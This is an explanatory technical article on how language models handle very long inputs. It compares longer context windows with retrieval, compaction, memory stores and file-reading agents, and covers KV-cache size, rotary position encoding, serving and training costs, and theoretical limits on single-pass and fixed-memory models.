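# How language models handle very long inputs: longer context windows compared with memory and agents

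## The choice between a longer window and a system around the model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces the text that follows. It can take in only a limited amount in one call, and many tasks involve far more, such as a company's correspondence, the files of a large lawsuit, or the source code of an operating system. Some developers build models with a larger limit and give them the whole input in a single call. Others keep the input outside the model and write a scaffold, a program around the model that selects the text for each call. The two approaches differ in cost and in how accurate they remain as inputs grow.

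### Tokens, attention and the context window

Models read text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters or three quarters of a word per token. Different models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process in one call. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to a million for current models. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) gives approximate sizes of 100,000 tokens for the first Harry Potter book, 3 million for the full US tax code and 300 million for the source code of the Linux kernel. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) puts *War and Peace* at about 753,000. A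 million-token window can therefore hold all of *War and Peace*, but only about a third of the tax code or one three-hundredth of the kernel.

A language model uses attention to relate one part of a text to another. For each token, it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and the better a key matches, the more of that earlier token's value the model adds to the current token's representation. In a complaint about a parcel, this is how the representation of "it" comes to include information from "parcel". The model repeats this process across many layers.

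*From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes the two phases of a model call. In the first, prefill, the model processes the prompt, and every attention layer stores each token's key and value in the KV cache. In the second, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, comparing each new token's query with everything in the cache and then adding that token's key and value. After a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the thousandth token of the answer involves about 101,000 cached positions in every layer. Long inputs require a lot of memory and computation because, in a standard model, the cache grows in proportion to the input's length and the attention work of prefill grows with the square of that length.

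Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to a "working memory", separate from what the model learned in training. Instructions, earlier messages, documents, tool descriptions, hidden reasoning and the answer all take up space in the window, and Anthropic's service rejects a prompt that alone exceeds it. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) defines the window more narrowly, as the largest input for one call. The difference matters when the answer is very long. The model retains nothing of a conversation between calls, so the surrounding program has to supply it again.

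### Long inputs and long histories

Belcak and colleagues distinguish two reasons that contexts grow long. In a long-input task, the source material is long from the start, as with a question about twenty annual reports. A long-horizon task may start from a single sentence but takes many successive actions, each depending on the results of earlier ones. Repairing a fault in a large software project is a typical example.

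The history in a long-horizon task grows as the agent works. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and carries out the actions the model requests. The program sends the task and the history so far, and the model replies with a request, such as opening a file. The program opens the file, adds the contents to the history and calls the model again. Tirmazi and colleagues note that one user message can set off dozens of these rounds. Every command and result stays in the history unless the program removes it.

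A long-input task can always become a long-horizon one. Belcak and colleagues do this by saving the input as ordinary text files, telling the model their names and giving it a command line with standard tools for reading part of a file. Researchers call this context offloading. For the annual reports, the model might search all twenty files for the word "impairment", read forty lines around each hit, note the figures and move on. No single call has to contain the full reports. The conversion also works in reverse. Once a program saves an agent's full history to a file, answering a question about an early step is a long-input task. Selective reading carries a risk that a single pass avoids, because the model has to predict which parts matter before reading them.

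Systems around the model differ mainly in how they choose the contents of each call. Retrieval searches the material and puts the best matches into the prompt with the question. In the standard version that Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested in *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, this happens once, in a fixed step. Compaction replaces a long history with a shorter summary or selection, usually when the history nears the context limit, so that work can continue. A memory store is a database of facts for later search. In Mem0, the system in *Beyond the Context Window* (2026), one model distils conversations into separate facts and another answers from the facts that a search returns. File-reading agents explore the material with keyword searches and short scripts they write; Cao and colleagues tried them on collections of up to three trillion tokens. Recursive language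 models, introduced in *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), hold the input as a variable in a programming environment, where the model writes code that can call models on pieces of it.

A good deal depends on whether the model can still consult the original text. Compaction summarizes the text before the next question arrives, so the model loses any omitted detail for the rest of the session, even if a full transcript is stored. Memory stores that keep only extracted facts have the same weakness. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents whose memory persists across sessions, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that condensing can delete the exact date or identifier a later action needs while the summary still scores well on overall recall. Files and variables keep the original intact, so the relevant parts can be selected after the question arrives.

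### Information density

Length alone is a poor guide to difficulty. *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (2024) argued that the hardest long inputs are those where the necessary information is both large in amount (its scope) and widely scattered (its dispersion), and found that researchers had rarely tested this combination. Qin and colleagues turned the two ideas into numbers. Let *L* be the length of the text, *S* the number of tokens of evidence, and *H* the distance from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last. Then

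scope = *S* / *L*, and dispersion = (*H* − *S*) / (*L* − *S*).

If the evidence in a 100,000-token text consists of two 300-token passages with 49,400 tokens between them, its scope is 0.6% and its dispersion is about 0.5. Qin and colleagues add reasoning depth, the number of steps in the longest chain where each step depends on the previous one. Asking which of two films came out first has depth two, because the two dates can be looked up independently but the comparison needs both.

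The test set has 6,550 questions on texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Their median scope was 0.66%, so many questions about long texts concern only a small part of the text.

To judge scaling, one also needs to know how the amount of necessary information grows with the input. Information density covers both this growth and how much of the input a correct answer depends on. Zhang and colleagues use it to sort tasks into constant, linear and quadratic classes.

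Suppose a company has 10,000 messages, each from a different customer and about 75 words long, which together come to about a million tokens. Someone wants the message that mentions a particular order number. The answer depends on only one message, however long the list is, and an ordinary keyword search can find it with very little computation.

Counting the messages that complain about a late delivery requires a judgement on each message, because customers word the complaint in many ways and no keyword catches them all. Twice as many messages therefore require twice as many judgements. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) built *Oolong* to test this kind of aggregation, and analysing thousands of customer interactions is one of the uses they had in mind.

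The third request is for all pairs of customers who meet a joint condition, for example that both messages describe the same incident. Every pair is a candidate, and 10,000 customers form 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs.

| Task | Class | Items that bear on the answer, 10,000 messages | The same, 20,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one message | Constant | 1 | 1 |
| Count the complaints | Linear | 10,000 | 20,000 |
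| List all pairs meeting a condition | Quadratic | about 50 million | about 200 million |

Some questions about pairs can be answered without quadratic work. If 3,000 of the customers complained of late delivery, the number of pairs of complainers is 3,000 × 2,999 / 2 = 4,498,500, which can be computed without examining any pairs. To rule out this shortcut, Zhang and colleagues wrote their own pair test so that the model must return the pairs themselves. Even then, if the condition depends on a label for each customer, a program can collect 10,000 labels from a model and generate the pairs in a loop. The output is still quadratic. At ten tokens a pair, listing the pairs of complainers would take about 45 million tokens, while Anthropic caps a single ordinary request at 128,000 tokens of output. A condition such as "both describe the same incident" is harder because it may require reading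 the two messages side by side.

The example favors systems that divide their input, since most customer messages make sense alone. Bertsch and colleagues concede that a program could solve the synthetic half of *Oolong* by labelling items one at a time and adding up the labels. For the other half, they used transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, where players discuss one event over many turns and sometimes revise it afterwards. Cutting such a transcript into pieces can separate a remark from what it refers to. Real correspondence falls between these two cases, because a message such as "same problem as last week" is hard to understand without the earlier one.

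### What it means to scale better

Four measures decide which approach scales better: accuracy as length grows, money, delay, and the largest input a method can handle at all.

Accuracy has to be measured at several input lengths, because models commonly lose accuracy well before the window is full. Researchers call this decline context rot, and they call the longest input that still gives acceptable results the effective context window. A method that is less accurate on short inputs can be more accurate on long ones if its accuracy declines more slowly.

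Cost and delay often rise together. Tirmazi and colleagues give the example of a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history, which the program condenses to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Reading the history costs $8 and writing the summary costs $5. At about 65 tokens a second, the writing alone takes about 26 minutes. Repeating this for every question would be far too slow and expensive, so most deployed agents keep using the old summary, even though it has lost some information. Delay is the hardest of the four to compare across studies because, as Zhang and colleagues caution, running times depend on the machine, the speed of the provider's service and whether calls run one after another or in parallel.

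Scores on inputs beyond a model's window can mislead about how large an input a method can handle. For collections too big for GPT-5's window, Cao and colleagues gave the model a random sample of documents totalling 100,000 tokens. It still answered 20% of the questions on one test and 27% on another. They think it had probably seen the material in training, so these scores don't measure how well it read the documents.

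The evidence on these measures includes mathematical proofs and architecture experiments. Proofs can establish what no system of a given type can do, however capable its model. Tirmazi and colleagues, for instance, prove how large a summary must be to answer a given set of questions within a given error. Such a proof cannot show how often real users ask the difficult questions. In architecture experiments, researchers change how a model attends to its input and measure the result. This links a gain or loss to a particular design, at least at the model size they could afford to train.

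Controlled tests keep the task fixed and vary the input length. The synthetic half of *Oolong* has questions at every power of two from about 1,000 to 4 million tokens, so a falling score reflects length rather than a change of subject. Its material is artificial, however. Studies of natural texts are more realistic but less conclusive about causes. Qin and colleagues, for example, describe their results as associations.

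Direct comparisons, which test a single pass and a system around the model on the same questions, come closest to the choice a developer faces. Their results apply to the particular models, prompts and budgets tested, and the samples can be small. Cao and colleagues drew 200 questions from each of their benchmarks. At an accuracy of around 60%, a score based on 200 questions has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so a gap of two or three points is weak evidence of a real difference.

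Vendors' documentation is the best source for limits, prices and default behaviour. It is less reliable on quality because vendors have a product to sell, so a vendor's admission of a weakness deserves more weight. For example, Anthropic tells its customers that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows.

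## Why a model cannot read past its window

A long input can fail in three ways. The service may refuse it because it exceeds a set limit. The model may process it but make errors because some tokens are farther apart than any were in training. Or the input may be within both limits, and the model may still use it poorly. These failures can produce the same test score but have different remedies. Long inputs can also be too expensive to process, even for a model that reads them well.

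### Refused requests

When a system refuses an input for being too long, it does so before the model runs. According to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude error messages*, the Claude app responds to a message that is too long with an error advising the user to attach fewer or smaller files or start a new conversation. Software for running models also returns an error. The one described in Modular's *PromptTooLongError* documentation includes the prompt's length and the limit, so that the calling program can shorten the prompt and try again. The operator sets this limit, which may be lower than what the model could process.

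Benchmark tables can show refused inputs as zeros. Zhang and colleagues list a score of 0% for GPT-5 on inputs of 6 to 11 million tokens, with an asterisk for runs that hit the input limit. GPT-5's window in that test was 272,000 tokens, so even the shortest input was about 22 times the limit. The model did no reasoning on these inputs, so the score shows only that the method can't handle their size. A much better or worse reasoner with the same window would also have scored zero.

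Scores are easier to misread when a service refuses only some of the questions. Suppose it refuses 40 of 100 questions and the model correctly answers 30 of the other 60. A table that counts refusals as wrong answers will show 30%, although the model correctly answered half of the questions it read. The problem is worse when a program cuts the prompt to fit, because the model then answers without some of the text and the score doesn't show that anything was removed.

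### Rotary position encoding and unseen distances

A model also needs a way to represent each token's position, so raising the limit is not enough. Comparing a query with a key does not by itself account for position. Some older models learned a separate vector for each position, so they cannot encode a position beyond the last one in their training (*Train Short, Test Long*, 2021). For example, a model with 2,048 position vectors has none for token 2,049.

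Most open-weight models, meaning those whose parameters anyone can download, now use rotary position encoding (RoPE). It turns each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position:

1. In each attention head, one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer, the query and the key are lists of numbers. If each list has 128 numbers, the model splits it into 64 pairs and treats every pair as an arrow in a plane.
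2. Each pair has its own speed of rotation, θᵢ = Θ^(−2i/128) radians per token, where *i* runs from 0 to 63. *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026) gives typical values of the base Θ as 10,000 to 1,000,000.
3. For a query at position *t*, the model turns arrow *i* by the angle *t*θᵢ. For a key at position *s*, it turns the arrow by *s*θᵢ.
4. The model then multiplies query and key. If the two arrows had lengths *a* and *b* and an angle φ between them before turning, the pair contributes *ab* cos(φ + (*t* − *s*)θᵢ). The attention score is the sum over all 64 pairs, apart from a fixed scaling factor.

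The score depends on the positions only through their difference, *t* − *s*. A word three tokens back therefore has the same effect at position 10 as at position 10,000, so it seems that a model should be able to handle texts of any length.

The slow pairs prevent this. With a base of 10,000, the fastest arrow turns one radian per token and completes a circle about every six tokens, while the slowest needs about 54,000. If the training texts were 8,192 tokens long, the slowest arrow turned at most 54 degrees. In a text of 16,384 tokens it turns up to 108 degrees, and its cosine, which was always positive in training (taking φ as zero), becomes negative. *Beyond Real* (2025) identifies these unfamiliar values as a cause of failure on longer texts, and notes that a pair shows its full range of values only if the training length covers a full turn. In this example, 14 of the 64 pairs never complete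 a turn during training.

Nothing in training constrained the scores that these new angles produce. Attention weights must add up to one, so if a distant token's score is too high, the tokens next to the query also lose weight.

The failure can be abrupt. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small models of 345 million parameters on texts of 8,192 tokens and tested them on three tasks: finding one planted fact, finding the right fact among several similar ones, and following a chain of variable assignments. Each task had 100 examples at every length. A model with ordinary attention and rotary encoding scored 100%, 99% and 42% at 8,000 tokens, and zero on all three tasks at 16,000.

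They then applied YaRN, a method that slows the slow rotations so that a longer text uses only angles seen in training, and also sharpens attention slightly. At twice the training length, for example, the slowest arrow turns at half speed. Without any retraining, the scores at 16,000 tokens rose from zero to 99% and 93% on the two retrieval tasks and 21% on variable tracking. The model could therefore already find the facts, and its original zeros on retrieval came from the way positions were encoded. At 128,000 tokens, however, the retrieval scores were only 44% and 39%, and variable tracking had fallen to 1%.

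Removing the position encoding doesn't solve the problem, because a model can learn positions without it. Hu and colleagues trained a model with no position encoding, in an architecture where each token attends to only selected parts of the text. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, its average score at 8,000 tokens rose from 82.3% to 88.7%, while its score at 128,000 tokens fell from 42.0% to 1.0%. A token's absolute position also became easier to read from the model's internal state. The model had apparently learned behavior that depended on the length of its training texts.

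### Attention spread over too many tokens

A model can also fail when every position is familiar. *Jet-Long* (2026) distinguishes unseen positions from a flattening of attention as the number of tokens grows. To turn scores into weights, the model raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose one relevant token scores 10 points higher than each of *n* irrelevant ones. Its share of the attention is

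*e*¹⁰ / (*e*¹⁰ + *n*), where *e*¹⁰ is about 22,000.

With 8,000 irrelevant tokens, the relevant one receives 73% of the attention. With 100,000 it receives 18%, and with a million about 2%. Its share falls, even though its score is unchanged, because the attention is divided among more tokens. To keep the share at 73% with a million irrelevant tokens, the lead in score would have to grow from 10 to about 14.8. The increase is the natural logarithm of 125, because a million is 125 times 8,000.

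Hu and colleagues studied this effect separately from unseen angles by using a variant of rotary encoding that drops the slow rotations. They measured the spread of attention by its entropy, which rose from 4.44 at 8,000 tokens to 7.07 at 64,000. This is roughly like going from attention divided evenly among 85 tokens to attention divided evenly among 1,180. Accuracy at finding the right fact among similar ones fell from 99% at 8,000 tokens to 4% at 32,000. They then multiplied the queries by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the position, which widens the gaps between scores. At 32,000 tokens this factor is only about 1.14, but it raised accuracy from 4% to 97%.

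A model can concentrate its attention and still attend to the wrong text. Native Sparse Attention, an architecture in the same study, lets each token attend to only a fixed number of text blocks, and its attention entropy barely changed with input length. But its accuracy on the single-fact task fell from 89% at 8,000 tokens to 25% at 32,000, as it became much less likely to rank the block containing the fact first. Large language models also tend to attend less to the middle of an input than to its ends, according to *Jet-Long*.

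Hu and colleagues tested small models beyond their training length, so their figures don't carry over to a large commercial model used within its advertised window. Developers can train a model on long texts, and it can learn to produce larger gaps between scores. But the arithmetic of dilution still applies and may be one cause of context rot.

### The size of the KV cache

Even a model free of these faults needs memory for everything it reads. In every layer, the KV cache holds one key and one value per token for each KV head. A KV head is a set of keys and values that one or more query heads consult. The size of the cache is therefore

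2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens.

*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) applies this formula to Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128, stored at 2 bytes per number. The result is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, per token. Since a token is about four characters of English, the cache takes up roughly 80,000 times as much space as the text. A million tokens need 328 GB, and 10 million need 3.3 TB. An Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre processor (GPU), has 80 GB of memory, so the cache for 10 million tokens would fill 41 H100s, not counting the 140 GB for the model's parameters.

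Measurements on a 16 GB GPU agree with the formula. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya, 2026) reports tests of three models of about 7 billion parameters. The original LLaMA used 512 KiB of KV cache per token and ran out of memory at 32,000 tokens, where the cache alone would need all of the GPU's memory. Qwen2.5, which has 4 KV heads instead of LLaMA's 32, used 56 KiB per token and held 64,000 tokens in 3.5 GiB.

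In the Llama-3-70B figure, 64 query heads already share 8 KV heads. Without sharing, the cache would be eight times larger. Other designs shrink the cache more. *KV-LTM* (2026) calculates 70,272 bytes per token for models of the DeepSeek-V3 type, which store compressed keys and values. For Kimi-Linear, where only 7 of 27 layers keep a growing cache, it gives 8,064 bytes per token plus a fixed amount per session. A million tokens would then take about 70 GB in the first case and 8 GB in the second. But the cache still grows in proportion to the input. A sliding window stops the growth by dropping old tokens from the cache. Mistral 7B, the third model that Kannekanti and colleagues tested, keeps 4,096 tokens, so its cache stops growing at 512 MiB.

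### Attention compared with the rest of the computation

When a model reads a prompt, it compares tokens with one another, which is called attention, and multiplies each token's representation by the model's parameters. The computation for these multiplications grows in proportion to the prompt's length, but attention grows faster and eventually requires more computation. Singh's formula for the prompt-reading phase can be used to calculate the prompt length at which this happens.

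A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. In one with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per token. That makes 2 × 70 billion = 140 billion operations per token, however long the input is.

For attention, the model compares a token's query with an earlier token's key. In one layer this takes 2 × 8,192 operations across all the heads, and adding the weighted value takes another 2 × 8,192. Over 80 layers, each earlier token therefore costs 4 × 8,192 × 80, or about 2.62 million operations. In a prompt of *n* tokens, the average token has *n*/2 tokens before it, so attention costs about 1.31 million × *n* operations per token. The ratio of the two is

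1.31 million × *n* / 140 billion, or about *n* / 107,000.

So the two kinds of work are equal at about 107,000 tokens. The last column of the table assumes, as Singh does, that an H100 achieves 70% of its peak speed.

| Input length | KV cache | Attention work ÷ parameter work | H100 time to read the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 33 GB | 0.94 | 39 seconds |
| 1 million tokens | 328 GB | 9.4 | 35 minutes |
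| 10 million tokens | 3.3 TB | 94 | 53 hours |

Increasing the input tenfold, from 1 million to 10 million tokens, makes the computation about 91 times larger. An operator would divide this work among many GPUs, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

The designs that shrink the cache don't necessarily reduce this work. When query heads share keys and values, each of the 64 query heads still makes its own comparisons, so the ratio stays the same. Sliding windows and sparse attention lower the ratio because they compare each token with fewer others. Layers that replace the growing cache with a fixed-size state also lower it. Mixture-of-experts models raise it because they use only some of their parameters for each token, so attention overtakes parameter work at a shorter length.

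### What a longer window costs to serve

To write each token of the answer, the GPU has to read the model's parameters and the whole cache from memory, which takes longer than the calculations. Services handle many requests together so that the GPU can read the parameters once for all of them, but each request normally has its own cache. Singh calculates that for Llama-3-70B, the GPU starts to read more cache than parameters at 427,000 tokens with a single request, and at 13,400 tokens each with 32 requests at once.

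Belcak and colleagues measured the combined effect on three open-weight models, using eight H100 GPUs for Qwen 3 Coder Next and sixteen each for GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. For each window size, they sent requests of random length up to that size, and the model wrote exactly 1,024 tokens in reply to each. They raised the number of simultaneous requests to find the highest total output per second the machines could sustain without evicting anything from the cache. Repeated measurements differed by at most 2%. They then converted output per second into dollars at a rental price of $3.85 per GPU-hour.

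With a window of 256,000 tokens instead of 16,000, each generated token cost 3.6 times as much for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times for Qwen 3 Coder Next. Qwen's cost rose by the largest factor even though three quarters of its layers use a cheaper form of attention. One likely explanation is that the model uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token, which makes its costs on short inputs so low that the cache makes a large difference.

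The test covers only the writing of answers. The prompt was already in the cache, so the test excludes the work that grows with the square of the input's length. All requests also used beginnings of the same long text, so they could share one cached copy. Users with unrelated documents would each need their own cache, so fewer requests would fit in memory and the penalty for long windows would probably be larger. The figures also depend on the setup. GLM and Kimi ran with parameters compressed to 4 bits, Kimi's cache was compressed as well, and other hardware could give different ratios.

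The slowdown was smaller when a machine served one user at a time. On a DGX Spark, a desktop computer from Nvidia, Belcak and colleagues found that the time per generated token roughly doubled for several models across the lengths they tested. This fits Singh's analysis, since reading the parameters takes most of the time when there is only one request.

Belcak and colleagues could not make such measurements for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, whose parameters are not public. Based on the average of the three open models, they assumed that generating a token with a 16,000-token window costs a fifth as much as with the model's full reference window. Their estimates of the savings from short contexts on these two models depend on that assumption.

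### What long-context training costs

Rescaling the rotations takes little compute, but it blurs the difference between neighbouring positions, which can harm performance on short texts. *Out of the Memory Barrier* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers of leading models therefore still extend the window through further training on long texts. This training involves the same growth in attention work. It also needs more memory, because adjusting the model's parameters means working backwards through the calculation, using stored intermediate results for every token in the text.

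*Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) measured training time for a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters on 512 GPUs. Each training step covered 4 million tokens, either as 512 texts of about 8,000 tokens or as 4 texts of about a million. A step took 5.1 seconds with the short texts and 35.8 seconds with the long ones, so training on the same amount of text took seven times as long.

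Almost all of the additional computation came from attention. The time spent multiplying by the parameters changed by less than 5%, while standard attention grew from 3% to 64% of the GPUs' total activity. Communication added to the delay because the system had to divide each million-token text among 128 GPUs, which then exchanged keys and values, and almost none of this exchange overlapped with useful calculation. Some of the model's layers already use a form of attention that takes less computation, so the increase would probably be steeper in a model that used standard attention throughout. Fan and colleagues measured only speed and memory, so their results don't show how well a model trained this way would use a million tokens.

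Better engineering can solve much of the memory problem. Li and colleagues built a system that processes a text in chunks, discards intermediate results and recalculates them when needed, and moves the cache to the computer's main memory. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on texts of 4 million tokens with a single H200, a GPU with more memory than the H100.

Time remains a constraint. With exact attention, their system processed 936 tokens a second on texts of 64,000 tokens, 504 at 128,000 and 266 at 256,000. Throughput fell by nearly half each time the length doubled, and one training step at 256,000 tokens took about 16 minutes. If the trend continued, a step at 4 million tokens would take about three days on one GPU. Sparse attention is much faster, processing 1,302 tokens a second at 256,000 tokens, but it only approximates the full calculation. Li and colleagues caution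 that its effect on tasks requiring information from the whole text needs further study.

Developers can limit the cost by using long texts for only a small part of training. Li and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that training on an amount of data equal to 5% of the original training data may be enough to extend a model's window to a commercial standard.

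## What proofs say about one pass, fixed memory and recursion

A model may be unable to work out an answer from a long text even when it has enough memory to process the text and the token positions are familiar from training. Proofs about such limits apply to every model of a given type that fits their assumptions, however well trained. Some of these assumptions are mild, but the conclusions depend heavily on others.

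### The bandwidth of a single step

A language model processes the first half of a prompt without knowing the second half, so whatever it stores about the first half has to serve any continuation. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, turned this constraint into a mathematical model, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO). It cuts the input at some point and divides the work among three functions:

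1. The prefix oracle reads the text before the cut and passes on *a* bits.
2. The attention function knows the text after the cut and selects tokens from before it, judging each one separately. At most *b* of them get through.
3. The suffix oracle receives the *a* bits, the *b* tokens and the text after the cut, and gives the answer.

The answer must be right wherever the cut falls. The functions can have unlimited computing power, so the only restriction is on how much information crosses the cut. A problem is BAPO-easy if some fixed *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of every length, and BAPO-hard otherwise.

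Attention can easily look up an item at a given position by fetching that one token, but deciding whether a string of bits contains more ones than zeros is hard. Suppose a string of 2,000 bits is cut in the middle. The first half can contain anything from 0 to 1,000 ones, so there are 1,001 possible counts. If the prefix oracle can pass on only 3 bits, it has 8 possible messages, so at least two counts, *i* and a larger *j*, must share a message. Suppose the second half contains 1,001 − *j* ones. If the first half has *j* ones, the total is 1,001 and ones are in the majority. If it has *i*, the total is at most 1,000 and they are not. The suffix oracle receives the same input in both cases, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of them.

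Attention could still reveal the difference by fetching tokens from the first half. The full proof prevents this by using first halves that share many tokens, arranged so that attention fetches only the shared ones. Similar arguments show that it is hard to find a path through a network of links, or to decide whether the last number in a list and two others add up to zero.

BAPO-hardness differs from information density. Whether a string has an even number of ones depends on every bit, but one bit is enough to summarize the part already read. Real models can also fail on BAPO-easy problems for other reasons. Schnabel and colleagues cite earlier work showing that transformers, the attention-based models described so far, have trouble learning this even-or-odd problem in a way that generalizes to longer strings.

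The argument is weakest in the step from BAPOs to actual models. Counting to a million takes only 20 bits, while a single key in Llama-3-70B has 128 numbers of 16 bits each. Schnabel and colleagues acknowledge that, according to older theory, the majority problem should be trivial for a transformer. They conjecture that trained models can accurately pass on only a small, constant amount of information, but say they don't know why. If the conjecture is true, the theorems apply to trained models.

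Their experiments fit the conjecture. They tested GPT-4o and models from the Claude and Gemini families on 100 examples at each length, without extended reasoning. Most models stayed accurate on the easy problems, but on the hard ones even the large models were no better than guessing at length 200. Models were also much better at finding one negative hotel review among positive ones than at judging whether most reviews were positive. These models are now old, and the pattern could have other causes.

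Some limits can be proved without such a conjecture. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a proof about chains of lookups in tables in the prompt, such as finding a person's manager, then that manager's office, then the office's landlord. A transformer with *L* layers can do *L* such lookups in one step only if its width grows as a power of the input's length. A given model has a fixed width, so it must fail at this task at some input length. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) extends this kind of result to models that mix full attention with linear attention, which takes less compute, and finds that even a very large number of linear layers doesn't remove the limit.

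### How much reasoning a long input needs

All these limits apply to a model that must answer at once. Schnabel and colleagues prove that if the model can write out intermediate steps, *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 are enough for any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve at all. The model writes down the complete state of a simple computer after every step, so each new token depends on only a few earlier ones. This can take an impractically large number of tokens.

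*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proves that for majority, triple matching and path finding, the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the input, whatever strategy the model uses. If the model uses too few tokens, the proof constructs two inputs with opposite answers that look identical to it at every step, so it writes the same text for both. The proof assumes constant bandwidth and a fixed vocabulary, because if the vocabulary could grow to suit the problem, a single token could hold the whole count. Some BAPO-hard problems need fewer tokens. For example, the number needed to follow a chain of pointers depends on the length of the chain, not the length of the input.

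BAPOs are a less reliable guide to how little reasoning is enough. If the model first copies out its input, one side of any cut contains a complete version, and a BAPO can then solve any problem because its functions have unlimited computing power. Tomlinson and colleagues call this the input-doubling loophole and close it by restricting the prefix oracle. Their lower limits hold with or without this restriction. In their tests on the three problems, GPT-5.2 used an amount of reasoning roughly linear in the input length, Gemini 2.5 Pro used more, and accuracy fell substantially when the reasoning budget was too small.

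If the number of reasoning tokens grows in proportion to the input length, the attention work grows with the square of that length, because every reasoning token attends to the whole input. Suppose a model reads the 10,000 customer messages from the earlier example, a million tokens in all, and writes ten tokens about each. In one attention head, reading takes about 500 billion comparisons between tokens and writing takes another 100 billion. If each message makes sense on its own, a program can instead send each one in a separate call and add up the labels itself. Reading then takes about 50 million comparisons and writing about 10 million.

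### What a fixed-size memory can hold

Some architectures avoid the growing KV cache by keeping a fixed-size state. The model updates this state after each token, and its output depends only on that state. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model cannot copy a text that contains more information than its state can hold.

The proof works by counting. A state of 10 bits has 1,024 possible values, but there are 1,048,576 different strings of 20 bits. Once the model has read a string, its copy depends only on the state, so it can produce at most 1,024 different copies. Its chance of copying a random string correctly is therefore at most 0.1%. In general, with a state of *b* bits and a random text of *m* bits, where *m* is larger than *b*, the chance of success is at most 2^(*b* − *m*), a limit that halves with each additional bit of text. More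 parameters or computing time make no difference, because the argument puts no limit on either.

The limit can be high in practice. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that a state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. By the same arithmetic, a million random tokens contain about 15.6 million bits, or 2 MB, and ordinary English contains less because it is partly predictable. The KV cache of Llama-3-70B is 328 GB for the same number of tokens. The proof shows that a fixed state must fail at some length, but that length could be more than a million tokens.

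A single lookup can need as much memory as copying the text. If the question comes after the text and may concern any part of it, the state must hold enough information to answer every possible question. Schnabel and colleagues note that looking up one of *n* bits in this setting requires passing on all *n* bits, whereas a model with attention only needs to attend to one token. A task of constant information density can therefore be easy for attention and as hard as possible for a fixed memory. The same difficulty arises when a summary replaces the original before anyone has asked a question. It disappears if the question comes before the text, because the model only has to remember the question and pick out the answer as it reads.

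Jelassi and colleagues also show how a small two-layer transformer can copy very long texts. It takes the last few tokens it has written, finds where they occur in the input and writes the token that follows them there. This works as long as no sequence of that length occurs twice in the input. For a million random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the probability that any sequence of four repeats is below one in six million. Real documents repeat phrases, so the transformer has to match longer sequences. Its memory grows with the input, which the counting argument shows is necessary.

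A model may also fail to learn to use the memory it has. Jelassi and colleagues trained models on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The fixed-state models' accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually. The strings contained so little information that the fixed state was probably not too small to hold them.

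### Tasks that compare every pair

Alman and Yu (2024) consider computing time instead of memory in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*. The task is to find the two least similar documents among *n*. They represent each document as a list of zeros and ones that records which keywords it contains, and measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists. Two documents with no keywords in common, such as one with only "parcel" and "late" and another with only "refund" and "broken", have a similarity of zero.

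Comparing every pair takes time proportional to *n*², ignoring the length of the keyword lists. Alman and Yu prove that no method can run in time *n*^(2−ε), for any fixed ε above zero, if a conjecture about a problem called Orthogonal Vectors is true. That problem asks whether any two lists in a collection have no 1 in the same place. Two such lists have a similarity of zero, the lowest possible value, so finding the least similar pair and checking whether its similarity is zero solves the problem. A faster method for finding that pair would therefore solve Orthogonal Vectors faster than the conjecture allows. Alman and Yu also prove a similar result for the most similar pair, though the proof is longer.

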